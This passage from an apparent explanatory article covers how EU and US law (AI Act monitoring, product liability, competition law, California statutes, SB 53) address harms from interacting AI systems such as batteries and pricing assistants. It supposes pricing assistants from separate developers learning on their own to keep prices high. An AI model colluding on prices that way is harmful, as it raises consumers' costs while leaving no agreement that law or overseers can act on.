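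The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI, come closest to requiring fleet monitoring. After release, the provider must collect data on how the system performs and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The high-risk rules would usually not cover an ordinary phone assistant or home battery.

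### Liability, competition law and the United States

Companies that have no duty to test may still have to pay for harm. The EU's new product liability rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and they treat software as a product. An injured person could claim against the device maker, a model maker whose defective component caused the harm, or an app developer whose software was defective. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it. A battery maker could therefore struggle to argue that its product was safe because it worked well alone.

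The rules cover injury, damage to private property and lost data, but not higher electricity bills. A claimant must also show that a defect caused the harm, which could be difficult if 100 batteries from three makers overloaded a transformer together. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be valid.

Competition law covers the higher bills, but it generally requires an agreement or some other contact between companies. Rivals may lawfully watch one another's prices and adapt. If pricing assistants from separate developers learned on their own to keep prices high, prosecutors might have no agreement to point to. Companies that share an app face a greater legal risk. In the *Eturas* case in 2016, the EU's highest court ruled that travel agencies could be presumed to have joined a cartel if they knew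 that their common booking system capped discounts and did nothing to distance themselves. An app developer that knowingly helps its customers align their prices can be liable too. A device or model maker that only supplied the technology and didn't know of the scheme would be much harder to hold liable.

American law has the same gap, since the main federal statute against price-fixing also requires an agreement. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using or distributing shared pricing software as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the software's prices. The law could apply to both the window cleaners and the developer of their app, but it would still be difficult to prosecute a case in which two assistants independently arrived at the same high price.

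California's safety law for advanced AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is over 500 times the estimate for the 3-billion-parameter model, not counting any artificial data. Product liability in the United States is mostly governed by state law, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product. Federal safety regulators can order recalls of medical devices and cars, so they could act on a dangerous interaction after it had appeared in use.
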